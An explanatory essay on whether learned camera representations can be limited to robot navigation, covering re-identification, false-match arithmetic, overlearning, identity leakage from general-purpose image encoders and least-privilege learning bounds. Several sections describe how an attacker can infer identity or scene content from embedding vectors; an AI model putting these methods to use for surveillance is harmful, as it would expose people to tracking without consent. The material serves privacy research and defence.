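# Restricting what a learned camera representation can be used for

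## Cameras, representations and secondary uses

A learned camera representation is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image and passes on in the image's place. A robot can steer using these numbers without anyone receiving the image itself. Researchers have therefore asked whether they can design a representation to serve one use and block all others, such as letting a robot find its way along a corridor without letting anyone identify the people in it. In *Private Multiparty Perception for Navigation*, Lu, Chiquier and Vondrick (2022) claimed a representation that can be used for navigation but not for face recognition. This matters in practice because cameras tend to outlast the purpose they were bought for, and some have gained face recognition years after installation.

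### From the scene to the robot's next move

An office building might use a small robot to deliver parcels. The robot's own camera has no view round corners, so the building's management has fixed another camera to the corridor ceiling. An outside contractor's routing service uses the ceiling camera's data to find the robot a free path past the people in the corridor.

Fixed cameras help a moving agent navigate around obstacles. Lu and colleagues simulated a world of lanes and obstacles with a camera at each of its four corners. When an obstacle lay on the shortest route, a network that had only a map and the agent's own view succeeded in 64.5% of cases. Adding the four fixed views raised this to 95.2%.

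The lens focuses light from the scene (floor, walls, a trolley, three people talking) onto the sensor, a grid of cells that each turn brightness into a number. Together these numbers make the raw image, which in an ordinary camera shows faces, clothing and perhaps the names on badges. The encoder, the first part of the neural network, turns the raw image into the representation. Lu and colleagues' encoder reduced an image of 2,700 pixels (45 by 60) to 32 numbers. A second network combined these with the other views and the map to choose the task output, one of five moves (north, south, east, west or stay). Training determines what the 32 numbers represent, by adjusting the encoder until the moves are correct, and no engineer assigns them a meaning.

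Designers differ on where along this chain data should leave the device. The *Privacy-Aware Camera 2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a camera that immediately turns raw images into vectors (lists of numbers), adds random noise, and sends only the vectors to the cloud, where larger models do the remaining work. In *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, Xu and Ayday (2026) choose a later point for household robots. Software inside the robot may build a full map with every object labelled, but only a reduced version goes to outside planners, logs and cloud services. A representation can therefore be unreadable numbers or a readable floor plan.

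The designated task is the one use the representation is meant to serve, which here is steering the robot. Any other inference from the same data is a secondary use, such as counting the people who go to lunch early, noticing a limp or recognising a face. Some secondary uses would be welcome, like raising the alarm when someone falls, but they are still secondary because nobody agreed to them when the camera was installed.

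A related term in the EU's AI Act is "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as the use that the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The intended purpose therefore depends on what the provider has documented, and the contractor's manual may mention only routing even though the 32 numbers can be used for much more.

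The distinction between the task and secondary uses is not always clear, either. The robot needs to detect that somebody is standing by the left wall but does not need to identify them. But if management wants it to leave extra room for wheelchairs, distinguishing wheelchair users from other people becomes part of the designated task.

### Verification, identification and re-identification

People use "face recognition" for several operations that differ in what they need and in what they can do to a passer-by.

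Verification is a one-to-one comparison. If an employee at a door claims to be Maria, the system compares their face with Maria's stored photograph. In identification, nobody has to claim an identity, and the system searches a whole stored set, known as the gallery, for the person in the image. The European Commission's page calls these "biometric verification" and "biometric identification". It also uses the term remote biometric identification for systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. A corridor camera that searched a staff gallery would fall under this term.

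Re-identification does not need a name at all. It matches a person in one camera's images with the same person in the images of other cameras whose fields of view do not overlap. In the usual test, as Asperti, Fiorilla and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification*, describe it, a network computes a vector for a query image and for every image in a gallery, and ranks the gallery by distance from the query. Bhuiyan, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of ReID*, write the rule as a formula:

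g* = the gᵢ in the gallery G for which d(f(q), f(gᵢ)) is smallest

Here q is the query image, the gᵢ are the gallery images, f is an encoder, which turns an image into a vector called a representation, and d is a measure of distance. Anyone who holds the routing service's vectors can therefore try the same comparison on them. Vectors from an encoder trained to tell clear floor from blocked floor will usually do worse at it than vectors from one trained to tell people apart, but how much worse has to be measured in each case.

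An anonymous record of someone's movements through a building is also easy to link to a name. If the system has linked six sightings of one person and that person then opens a door with a staff card, the name on the card can be attached to all six. Hiding the face is not enough to prevent this, because re-identification uses the whole figure. Early methods compared colour and texture, and later ones learn features of separate body parts.

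How well this matching works outside the laboratory is less certain. Asperti and colleagues report that the best systems trained on labelled images have almost saturated the standard benchmarks, but that such systems tend to overfit to their training data and struggle in new environments. Bhuiyan and colleagues note that a match can fail because posture, viewpoint and lighting change, or because two different people look much alike. Matching is harder in a hospital corridor where people wear identical scrubs than on a shopping street.

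### What one false match in 10,000 means

All three operations rest on similarity scores. A system declares a match when the score is above a threshold, which sometimes happens with two different people. The false accept rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system calls a match. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, calls this the false match rate. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) follows an international standard and reserves "false accept rate" for transactions in which a person may get several attempts. When a person gets only one attempt, the two rates are about the same.

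Suppose the rate is 1 in 10,000. At the door, an impostor who claims to be Maria has one chance in 10,000 of getting in, which sounds safe. Now a visitor whom nobody has enrolled walks down the corridor, and the system searches for the visitor's face in a gallery of 10,000 strangers. It makes 10,000 comparisons, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000 of going wrong, and so produces about one false match on average. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance of at least one false match as

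1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

for a false-accept rate f and a gallery of N people. With these numbers that is about 63%. (Some searches return two or three wrong people, which is why the average is still one.) When N times f is far below one, the formula shrinks to N × f.

Even a small false-accept rate can produce several false alarms a day. In NIST's example, a casino enrols 500 known cheats and sets its system to a false-accept rate of one in a million per comparison. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching somebody on the list, so with 10,000 visitors a day the staff can expect five false alarms. A corridor camera that checked everyone who passed against a list would produce false alarms in the same way.

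The formula assumes that the software compares the new image with every gallery entry and that the comparisons are independent. According to NIST, most search algorithms work this way, but a significant minority do not, and some of those keep the false alarm rate steady as the gallery grows. A single quoted rate can also fail to reflect large differences between groups. For one algorithm, at a threshold with a nominal rate of 3 in 100,000, NIST measured a rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

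Because of this arithmetic, a claim that a representation "prevents identification" means little unless it states a gallery size. If engineers weaken the corridor vectors until the best matcher for them has a false-accept rate of 1 in 100, searching a gallery of 10,000 returns about 100 wrong people. But an attacker who knows that only 20 people work on that floor can search a gallery of 20, and gets a false match in only about one in five searches. Even the larger search cuts 10,000 candidates to about 100, provided the right person also scores above the threshold.

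### Three attackers and what each can reach

An attacker here is anyone who tries to draw a secondary inference from data released for the designated task. The corridor has three attackers, and a measure that stops one may not stop another.

An outsider might copy the routing service's stored logs or tap the link between camera and service. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots that run on large pretrained models, finds that eavesdropping is the dominant privacy risk at the level of the robot itself. The outsider gets the representations, and perhaps the moves that went with them, but no raw images. However, the outsider can keep the copied vectors until better tools for reading them arrive.

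The routing service receives the representations legitimately but might use them for something else. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case, in which people agree to one use of their data and want to keep the provider from inferring anything more. The service knows far more than a thief would. Xu and Ayday assume that their attacker knows the data format, the task and the method that produced the representation, because a service must understand the data it uses. If the service also has a copy of the encoder, it can run photographs of known people through it, collect the resulting vectors and train a network to infer identity from them.

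The operator is the organisation that controls the camera, its software and its raw footage, which in the example is the building's management. (In the AI Act, "operator" covers everyone from manufacturer to distributor, and an organisation that uses a system under its own authority is a "deployer".) Management does not need to attack the 32 numbers because it can run face recognition on the video. Xu and Ayday exclude this case by assuming that the software inside the robot can be trusted, and they offer no protection if someone takes it over.

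| Point in the pipeline | Outsider | Routing service | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens and sensor | no | no | yes, and can replace them |
| Raw image | no | no | yes |
| Encoder | perhaps a copy | often a copy | yes, and can replace it |
| Representation | yes, once stored or sent | yes | yes |
| Task output | if the service logs it | yes | yes |

A restriction does not protect against an attacker who can access the data before it is applied. Encrypting the stored logs stops the thief but not the service, which has the key. Adding noise to the vectors hampers both the thief and the service but makes no difference to management. Blurring the video typically does not stop the operator. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB* (2026) points out that methods that blur or anonymise typically have to capture the clear image first. Only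 a lens or sensor that never forms a recognisable image restricts the operator, who can still replace the camera.

Access to the system matters more than job title. A burglar who takes the video recorder from the basement has the same access as the operator. So does the contractor, if management also hires it to look after the cameras.

Public unease seems to focus on how the operator handles images. In the 2026 user study *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, most participants were uncomfortable with robots storing clear images of private information. Restricting what leaves the device does not by itself remove those images.

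### Bits, proofs and measurements

Researchers often use mutual information to measure how much a representation still reveals about a person. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the left side of the corridor is blocked half the time, and one number in the representation is always 1 when it is blocked and 0 when it is free. Reading that number removes all uncertainty about whether the left side is blocked, so the mutual information between the number and the state of the corridor is one bit. If the number were wrong 11% of the time, the mutual information would be about half a bit, and if the number had no connection with the corridor, the mutual information would be zero.

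A short representation may also have enough capacity to identify a person. Singling out one person among 10,000 equally likely people takes about 13.3 bits. One choice among five moves can carry at most about 2.3 bits, whereas 32 numbers stored at a common computer precision of 32 bits each can hold up to 1,024. The encoder may leave most of that capacity unused, but a representation's small size alone doesn't establish that it is safe.

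A designer wants the representation to have high mutual information with the right move and low mutual information with identity. Stadler and colleagues use the first as one of their measures of usefulness. For leakage they use a related measure, which is how many times more likely the best possible guess about a person is to be right with the representation than without it. Mutual information is an average, so it can understate how exposed one person is. If one employee appears in one image out of 1,000 and the representation flags that employee without fail, the flag carries only about 0.011 bits, even though that employee is completely exposed.

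Stadler and colleagues define leakage by an attacker who makes the best possible guess from the data, so a proven limit on that attacker holds for every other attacker, including those using methods nobody has invented yet. Researchers who measure leakage instead train particular networks to read identity from the vectors and report how often the networks succeed. Success shows that the vectors contain identity information, but if these networks fail, other methods might still find it.

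Xu and Ayday state that their measured attacks do not set an upper bound on what someone could infer. They also checked whether their attacks made sufficient use of the information an attacker would have. Only 7 of the 33 pairings of a representation with an attack did, and they reran the other 26 with fuller inputs.

A proof that a camera representation limits identification depends on assumptions about the data and about what else the attacker knows. Suppose the vectors from a corridor camera provably carry at most one bit about who is present. Picking a stranger out of 10,000 people takes about 13.3 bits, but if the attacker has a cleaning rota that lists two people for that night, one bit is enough to tell which of them is there.

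## Why a network trained for one task also learns about people

An engineer who trains the corridor camera's encoder only to steer a robot might expect its 32 numbers to be only about steering. Training does not guarantee this. After each batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce a penalty called the loss. A common choice is

−log p(y | z)

where z is the representation, y is the correct move, and p(y | z) is the probability that the network assigns to that move. Only this probability affects the loss. Suppose the part of the network that picks the move uses 20 of the 32 numbers, while the other 12 vary with the height and clothing of whoever is in view. Setting those 12 to zero would change no move and leave the loss exactly as it was, so the algorithm has no reason to do it.

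The representation contains information about people because the features that help with one visual task help with many others. A network has to pick out edges, colours and the outlines of bodies to detect that somebody is blocking the left side of the corridor. The same features help to distinguish a tall man in a red coat from a short woman in a grey one.

### A gender classifier that could identify 500 people

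In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) named this effect "overlearning", which means that a network learns attributes that are not part of its training task. They trained networks for simple tasks on seven datasets of images, text and medical records, and then tried to predict a different attribute from each network's representation.

One dataset, FaceScrub, supplied 74,000 photographs of 500 people, which were shrunk to 50 by 50 pixels. The network's only task was to classify each face as male or female. It had three layers that detect local patterns, followed by two that combine them, the last of which produced 64 numbers per face. Because this layer is closest to the answer, one might expect those numbers to contain little information besides gender.

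The attacker in this experiment sees the 64 numbers but not the photograph. The attacker also has half as many labelled photographs as the designers used for training, and uses the encoder to turn each one into 64 numbers. The attacker then trains a small network to predict the person's name from those numbers. This network named the right person in 33.65% of new photographs, compared with 1.42% for always guessing the most frequent person. Gender explains little of the difference, since knowing only the gender would have raised the 1.42% to at most 2.84%.

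The other image datasets gave similar results:

| Dataset | Task and accuracy | Attribute the attacker read | Guessing | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | gender, 98.8% | which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| UTKFace | gender, 90.4% | race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Places365 | indoors or outdoors, 91.4% | type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| PIPA | identity, 77.3% | whether two people are in the same photo | 68.5% | 88.0% |

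The FaceScrub attacker already had pictures of all 500 people. In the corridor, the equivalent attacker is a routing service that has the staff photographs. The result is little evidence that an attacker could identify someone whose photographs it doesn't have.

To find out when overlearning starts, Song and Shmatikov trained one network to classify gender and another to identify people, and compared their layers during training. The lower layers became similar very early, so stopping training sooner is unlikely to help. On FaceScrub, even the higher layers were similar. They also trained gender classifiers on equal numbers of images from 50 people and from 500. The classifier trained on 500 people moved further from its random starting point, and they conjecture that varied data push a network towards more general features. If so, training a robot on thousands of different people to make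 it safe around all of them may also make it easier to tell them apart from its representation.

### Re-purposing the network, and trying to censor it

An attacker who has the network itself can also retrain it for a different task. Song and Shmatikov kept the pattern-detecting layers of the gender classifier, put new layers on top and trained the result to identify people, using 2% to 10% as much data as the original training used. These networks were 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate than networks trained from scratch on the same small sets. The gain was below 5 points for race and for type of scene, and practically zero for the medical records. The attacker does not need the original training photographs, so deleting them does not prevent this retraining.

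Reading vectors is the attack available to the outsider and the routing service. A re-purposed network needs images as input, so it is mostly useful to the operator, who could just as well buy face recognition software.

Song and Shmatikov then tried to censor identity. Their first method was adversarial training, which trains the encoder to make a second network fail at predicting identity from its output. This lowered the attack's accuracy on FaceScrub only from 33.65% to 30.23%. Their second method penalised an estimate of the mutual information between the representation and identity, and lowered accuracy to 10.61%. But an attacker can also train a separate network to recognise people, then learn to convert the censored vectors into the ones that network would have produced. This raised accuracy to about 40% against the first method and 16% against the second. The original attack reached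 only 33.65% on uncensored vectors, so it must have missed some of the identity information in them.

They concluded that overlearning is intrinsic to some tasks, but their own results are more mixed. On Places365, the second method cut the accuracy of inferring scene types to 2.29%, close to guessing, and lowered accuracy on the main task by only 1.6 points. In the FaceScrub network, moderate censoring of the first layer removed nearly all the advantage of re-purposing and lowered gender accuracy by 1.7 points, although the strongest setting lowered it by 45 points. Stadler and colleagues later proved that some leakage is unavoidable in any useful representation.

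Censoring is also limited because the designer has to name the attribute in advance and have examples of it. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, so a censor would have had no racial differences to learn from. The attack still inferred the race of new faces with 61% to 62% accuracy, about as well as when the classifier had trained on all races.

### One encoder for many products

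These were small networks with one task each. Developers now often start from a large general-purpose encoder trained by someone else. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Meta trained DINOv2 without captions, to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. A developer can leave such an encoder unchanged, or "frozen", store one vector per image and train a small network on top for each product. The building's management could use the same vectors to route robots, find lost bags and count free desks. Because the encoder stays frozen, the designated task has no influence on what the vectors contain.

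*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) tested how well such encoders match faces without being trained to do so. The test compares the vectors of two photographs, with the threshold set so that 1% of pairs of different people count as a match. A vector with no information about identity would also match about 1% of same-person pairs. On LFW, a standard collection of news photographs, the largest CLIP models matched 91.73% of same-person pairs, and the best version of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart to CLIP, matched 96.77%. The DINOv2 models matched 25% to 31%. LLaVA-1.5, an assistant that answers questions about pictures, matched 91.73%, the same as CLIP, whose frozen encoder it uses.

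SAM, which Meta trained to outline objects, scored only about 5% at matching faces. Simple classifiers usually predicted gender with more than 95% accuracy from CLIP's and DINOv2's vectors, but with only 63% to 86% accuracy from SAM's. For ethnicity, most of the classifiers that used SAM's vectors scored exactly 76%, the share of the largest group, so they had probably learned nothing. These results are encouraging for a designer whose robot needs to know where people are but not who they are. However, an encoder that is poor at matching faces may still be good at matching another part of the body. The same SAM encoders matched 73% to 82% of same-person pairs on one of two collections of close-up iris images, again at 1% false matches.

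An attacker who copied the logs of two buildings may be able to match people across them even if the buildings use different encoders. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) compared CLIP's vectors with those of ALIGN, an encoder that Google trained separately. When the vectors were unaltered, only 0.37% of same-person pairs matched at a false match rate of 1%. The researchers then used photographs of one group of people to fit a linear map, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. On photographs of other people, the map raised the share of same-person pairs that matched to 57.29%.

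### Reading a scene from its vector

A vector can reveal details of a scene that matter even when they don't identify anyone. In *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recovered descriptions of pictures using only their vectors, also called embeddings. Their attacker has no access to the victim's encoder, but does have some images and the vectors the encoder produced for them.

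The attacker first runs these images through an encoder of their own and finds the linear map that best turns the victim's vectors into theirs. If the rows of V are the victim's vectors and the rows of A are the attacker's, the map is

W = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀA

The attacker then uses a retrieval model, which they have trained on public captioned images, to find the short tags that best fit a converted vector. A tag might be an object with an adjective, or two things and the relation between them. A language model turns the top ten tags into a sentence. The attacker can also have an image generator draw a rough picture from the converted vector, and have a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) describe it.

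Chen and colleagues tried this attack on vectors from CLIP and from the commercial encoders of Google, Cohere and Nomic. They scored the resulting sentences with Rouge-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 100. With 10,000 known pairs, the attack scored nearly 50 against sentences that a language model had written from the correct tags. That comparison favors the attack, and scores against human captions were only 10 to 30. The attack recovered the general scene best, with an F1 score of about 0.75 to 0.88. F1 combines how much of the output is right with how much of the truth it covers. The attack was much worse at recovering relations between objects, where the score was below 0.1 for some models.

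Chen and colleagues also report a Rouge-L score above 20 with a single known pair, and conclude that one leaked data point is enough to make vectors vulnerable. The formula does not support this. With one pair, v and a, the map turns any other vector u into

(u·v / |v|²) a

which is always a multiple of a. The retrieval step ignores length, so the attacker gets practically the same tags for every picture. A score of 20 is therefore roughly what a stock sentence would earn, and the results with thousands of pairs are the ones to worry about.

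In the corridor, an attacker with that many pairs might learn that two people stood by a trolley, but could easily be wrong about who was pushing it. Several such descriptions together may still point to one person. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 vision-language models on 36 private attributes. It found that the privacy risk came mainly from the models' ability to connect details, rather than from what they could see in any one image.

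### Putting names to faces, and matching whole bodies

Because CLIP was trained on captions, it can also link some faces to names. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) turned phrases like "a photo of [name]" into text vectors for 500 celebrities and matched each face to the closest one. The match was correct for 88.7% of the images. An attacker using this method needs a list of names but no photographs of the people on it.

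This works much less well for people who are not famous. In a second test, on LFW, CLIP named 87.1% of the images of people with more than 50 photographs in the collection, but only 16.0% of the images of people with just one. Even those people had been in the news, so an ordinary employee would probably be harder to name. CLIP also does worse when some images show people who are not on the list of names. When the list covered only half of the celebrities in the test, and the threshold accepted 1% of the images of the others as matches, CLIP correctly named 55.5% of the images of those on the list.

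A ceiling camera often captures clothes and posture more clearly than faces. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) compared eleven encoders on nine collections of whole-person images. It used mean average precision, which is 100% when every image of the right person ranks above every image of anyone else. On MSMT17, which has 4,101 people and 15 cameras, frozen CLIP models scored 0.10% to 0.14% and frozen DINOv2 models just under 0.4%. A version of CLIP fine-tuned (trained further) for re-identification scored 66.22%. Across all nine collections, scores never exceeded 2.7% for frozen CLIP or 4.7% for frozen DINOv2. SigLIP2, a newer captioned-image encoder from Google, did better. On photographs of celebrities it scored 15.32%, compared with 7.93% for the fine-tuned CLIP. Balasubramanian attributes this to the celebrities' presence in SigLIP2's web training data.

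*Front-to-Back* (2026), a study of matching vehicles, attributes the low scores to the way general-purpose encoders learn to group similar things. Two white sedans may therefore get nearly the same vector. An encoder with a low average score can still make some correct matches. In *From Poses to Identity* (2025), an encoder with no re-identification training had a mean average precision of 3.34%, but its first choice was right for 11.4% of queries.

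With further training, the same encoders become very good at the task. *Not All Starting Points Are Equal* (2025) reports that fine-tuned versions of CLIP and EVA-02, another general-purpose encoder, rank the right person first in about 98% of searches on a standard benchmark. *Generalizable Object Re-Identification via Visual In-Context Prompting* (2025) adapts DINOv2 without changing its weights, by feeding extra learned inputs into each layer. Both methods require processing the images again. The operator can do that, but a routing service that holds only vectors from the frozen encoder can only train a network on top of them.

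### Too weak for a large gallery, perhaps not for a small one

A false match rate of 1% is too high for searching a large gallery, so face recognition operators usually choose a rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) found that at 1 in 10,000, CLIP accepted only 3.5% to 19.8% of true matches and DINOv2 only 1.5% to 5.7%.

In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison, with 50,000 people in five groups. At the same false-match rate, CLIP matched 30.86% of same-person pairs, while AdaFace, a dedicated face recogniser, matched 99.29%. Using CLIP to search for an enrolled person in a gallery of 10,000 would find the right person about three times in ten and also return one wrong person on average, so roughly three quarters of all matches would be wrong.

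The gap is sometimes narrower. On IJB-C, a benchmark that pools several images of each person, Sony and colleagues measured a true match rate of 54.48% for CLIP and 73.17% for AdaFace at one false match in a million. Adding scores from BLIP-2, another general-purpose model, to AdaFace's raised the rate to 85.81%, so BLIP-2 must encode something useful that AdaFace does not. Some of this information may come from hair, ears and shoulders. When they widened the crop around the LFW faces to include these, OpenCLIP's true match rate at one false match in 10,000 rose from 64.97% to 81.73%. Some of that gain could also come from the background, since news photographs of one person are often taken at the same event.

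A rate of 1% is enough for an attacker who knows that only 20 people work on the floor, and CLIP matched more than 90% of same-person pairs on LFW at that rate. But LFW consists largely of clear, front-facing pictures. On a version of it with large differences in pose, the same CLIP models matched only about a third of the pairs, and a ceiling camera is probably closer to that case. However, someone who walks down the corridor forty times a week gives the attacker forty attempts, although a bad camera angle would spoil many of them in the same way.

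## What a task-only guarantee can mean, and its proven limits

Several research groups had proposed learning a representation that contains what the robot needs and nothing else. Stadler and colleagues defined this idea precisely and proved that no useful representation can satisfy the definition when the correct answer is always at least slightly uncertain. Under that condition, a better training method could not eliminate overlearning entirely. The proof shows that a useful representation must leak some information beyond what the task needs, but it doesn't show that this information includes identity.

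### From permissions to inferences

The idea comes from computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, wrote that every program and user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In one of their examples, an airline might let a reservation agent book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but not print the passenger list. This limits the damage if the agent makes a mistake or turns dishonest.

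A computer can enforce such permissions because it can either carry out or block an action. It has much less control over information it has already released. Saltzer and Schroeder called such control "putting strings on information", and in 1975 they knew of few systems that attempted it. Their example was a client who wants to stop a tax adviser from passing income figures to a mailing-list firm. A camera that exports a representation has the same problem. The routing service can run any computation on the corridor's 32 numbers, so any restriction must be built into the numbers themselves.

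Stadler and colleagues therefore define a privilege as the ability to learn the value of one attribute, such as a person's age or name. Under their least-privilege principle, a representation must reveal nothing beyond what the task's answer itself reveals. (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, use the same phrase for limiting which of a language model's internal computations a request can reach, which is a different matter.)

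### How much better can an attacker guess?

Let X be the image, Z the representation, Y the correct answer to the task and S some attribute. An attacker without any data does best by guessing the most common value of S, while an attacker who has Z makes the best guess that Z allows. The attacker's gain is

log₂ [ P(correct guess with Z) / P(correct guess without Z) ]

so a gain of one bit means that the chance of being right has doubled. In Song and Shmatikov's experiment, the attack on the gender classifier raised the chance of naming a person from 1.42% to 33.65%, a gain of about 4.6 bits.

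The same formula, with Y in place of S, measures how useful the representation is. Suppose the left side of the corridor is blocked half the time, and the routing service can predict this from the representation with 95% accuracy. Then the usefulness is log₂(0.95/0.5), or about 0.93 bits.

No designer can list every attribute that an attacker might want. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, dealt with this by taking the largest gain over all possible attributes, which they call maximal leakage. The number of possible attributes is infinite, but they proved that a short formula gives the answer:

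L(X→Z) = log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z | x)

Each value the encoder can output has a highest probability, given by the image most likely to produce it. The leakage in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. An encoder that always outputs the same value has a sum of 1 and leaks nothing. An encoder that outputs "blocked" for some images and "clear" for the rest has a sum of 2 and leaks one bit. If it flips its output at random 5% of the time, the sum is 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.9, and the leakage is 0.93 bits.

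If the output is always correct before flipping, the flipped output's usefulness is also 0.93 bits, so the designer can reduce this release's leakage only by making the output wrong more often. The formula does not depend on how common each image is, as long as it can occur, so the designer can use it without knowing who will walk down the corridor.

### Allowing for what the answer gives away

A strict version of the principle would limit the attacker's gain to γ bits for every attribute except the task label. Stadler and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the usefulness of such a representation cannot exceed γ either. However, this requirement is too strong. For example, if red hats are rare, the attribute "the left side is blocked and nobody in view is wearing a red hat" is almost the same as the label, so any release that helps the robot will reveal it.

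The people using a service must be willing to reveal at least the answer. The task's fundamental leakage is whatever an attacker can infer from the answer alone, and no choice of representation can remove it, even when it is uncomfortable. In LFWA+, a collection of labelled face photographs, the label "Attractive" has a correlation of −0.31 with the label "Male", so a service that learns only the first label also learns a little about gender. In the corridor, the answer "blocked" at three in the morning means somebody may be in the building, and if only one cleaner works nights, that person is probably the cleaner.

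The revised definition limits only what the representation adds to the answer. A representation satisfies the least-privilege principle with limit γ if, for every attribute S,

P(correct guess from Z and Y) / P(correct guess from Y alone) ≤ 2^γ

With γ = 0, the representation adds nothing at all. Even then, the release can still be harmful if the answer itself is.

### Theorem 2 and why it holds

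Stadler and colleagues' main result, Theorem 2, is that the representation's usefulness still cannot exceed γ under this relaxation, provided that every label has nonzero probability for every image. This assumption is natural when labels are a matter of opinion, such as whether a face is smiling.

In the corridor example the usefulness is 0.93 bits, so for some attribute, adding the representation to the label must multiply the attacker's chance of guessing correctly by at least 1.9. If the attribute is very hard to guess, that chance might rise from one in a million to 1.9 in a million.

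The proof is short. An attacker who already knows the answer y needs to consider only the images compatible with y, so the leakage formula becomes

L(X→Z | Y) = log₂ max_y Σ_z max_{x possible given y} P(z | x)

Under the assumption, every image is compatible with every answer. Knowing the answer therefore removes no image from consideration, and the formula gives the same value as it did without the answer. Stadler and colleagues themselves call this step surprising. The rest follows because everything Z reveals about Y comes through the image, so Z cannot be more useful for Y than its maximal leakage about X:

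usefulness ≤ L(X→Z) = L(X→Z | Y) ≤ γ

The argument does not depend on the network or how it was trained, so no future training method can escape the result. However, the middle step depends only on which combinations of image and label are possible, not on how probable they are. A useful representation can achieve γ = 0 if the image always determines the correct label, but the theorem applies in full if even one label in a billion is wrong in a way that could affect any image. A guarantee that fails because of one error in a billion is probably stricter than most people have in mind when they ask for a camera that can only be used to steer robots.

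### An attribute like a lottery ticket

Issa and colleagues' proof constructs an attribute that reaches the maximum. It assigns each image its own set of labels, with more labels for common images, so that every label is about equally likely to occur. The attribute is a label drawn at random from the current image's set. It is almost impossible to guess without the representation and somewhat easier to guess with it. Guessing this attribute amounts to identifying the exact image. A slightly better guess at that would matter little, and the theorem guarantees nothing about attributes such as age, gender or name.

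The definition also favours the attacker by letting the attribute depend on the label as well as the image. Issa and colleagues call this conservative and note that the alternative seems considerably harder to analyse.

The effect can be large. Suppose a fixed rule turns each image into "blocked" or "clear", the true state of the corridor agrees with the rule 95% of the time whatever the image, and the camera releases only the rule's output. The release is a single binary value, yet by this definition it leaks a full bit beyond the label, a factor of two. If attributes may depend only on the image, the factor drops to 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Almost all of the leakage in this case involves attributes that combine the image with whether the label matches the rule's output.

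The theorem can also greatly understate what leaks. A two-way label such as gender has a usefulness of at most one bit, so the theorem never requires more than one bit of leakage from a gender classifier. But when Song and Shmatikov attacked such a classifier to infer people's names, they gained about 3.6 bits more than gender alone would have allowed.

### Twelve attributes of a face

Stadler and colleagues tested whether ordinary attributes leak as well, using the 13,143 images of LFWA+. They chose 12 yes-or-no labels that people could plausibly disagree about, such as "Smiling" and "OvalFace". For each pair of labels, they trained a network on one and let an attacker try to infer the other from the network's last-layer features. The attacker also had the correct task label and a fifth of the images to learn from, and used a random forest, which takes a vote among 50 decision trees. A second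 attacker saw only the task label, which gave an estimate of the fundamental leakage.

For every task, the attacker gained more from the features on at least one other attribute than the network gained on its own task. Features from a network trained to detect smiles helped the attacker most with the label "White". The features for "OvalFace" revealed a lot about gender, and those for "HeavyMakeup" revealed "PaleSkin" and "Attractive". The same pattern held for a larger network, earlier layers and hospital records.

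The researchers then used gradient reversal, a form of adversarial training, to try to censor the attribute that leaked most in each network. The censored attribute leaked less, but another leaked more, and in every case at least one attribute's leakage still exceeded the network's gain on its own task. Stadler and colleagues call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. A designer who censors gender in the corridor vectors therefore needs to measure the leakage of age, race and every other attribute again afterwards.

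The comparison between gain and usefulness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gain depends on how common the majority answer is. If 90% of faces share a label, even a perfect network gains only log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, and the gain for an attribute that splits the faces evenly can easily exceed that. The finding that the features revealed more than the label did is stronger evidence, although none of the 12 attributes was a name.

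### Counting bits to protect a face

Maximal leakage can also work in the designer's favour. A release of k bits has at most 2^k possible values, and each value adds at most 1 to the sum in the formula, so the leakage is at most k bits about anything whatsoever. For an attacker who wants to name one of N equally likely people,

P(correct name) ≤ 2^k / N

With 1,000 people, a single bit can raise the chance from 1 in 1,000 to at most 2 in 1,000. This limit holds for every attacker, however much computing power or training data they have.

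| Release | Possible values | Limit for 1,000 people | Limit for 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| blocked or clear, once | 2 | 0.2% | 10% |
| one of five moves, once | 5 | 0.5% | 25% |
| blocked or clear, five times | 32 | 3.2% | none |
| one of five moves, five times | 3,125 | none | none |
| 32 numbers, each rounded to two values | 4.3 billion | none | none |

"None" means that the formula gives more than 100%, so the bound is useless for a representation of any ordinary length. Even if the designer rounded each of the corridor's 32 numbers to a single bit, the bound would not rule out an attacker picking out one person among four billion.

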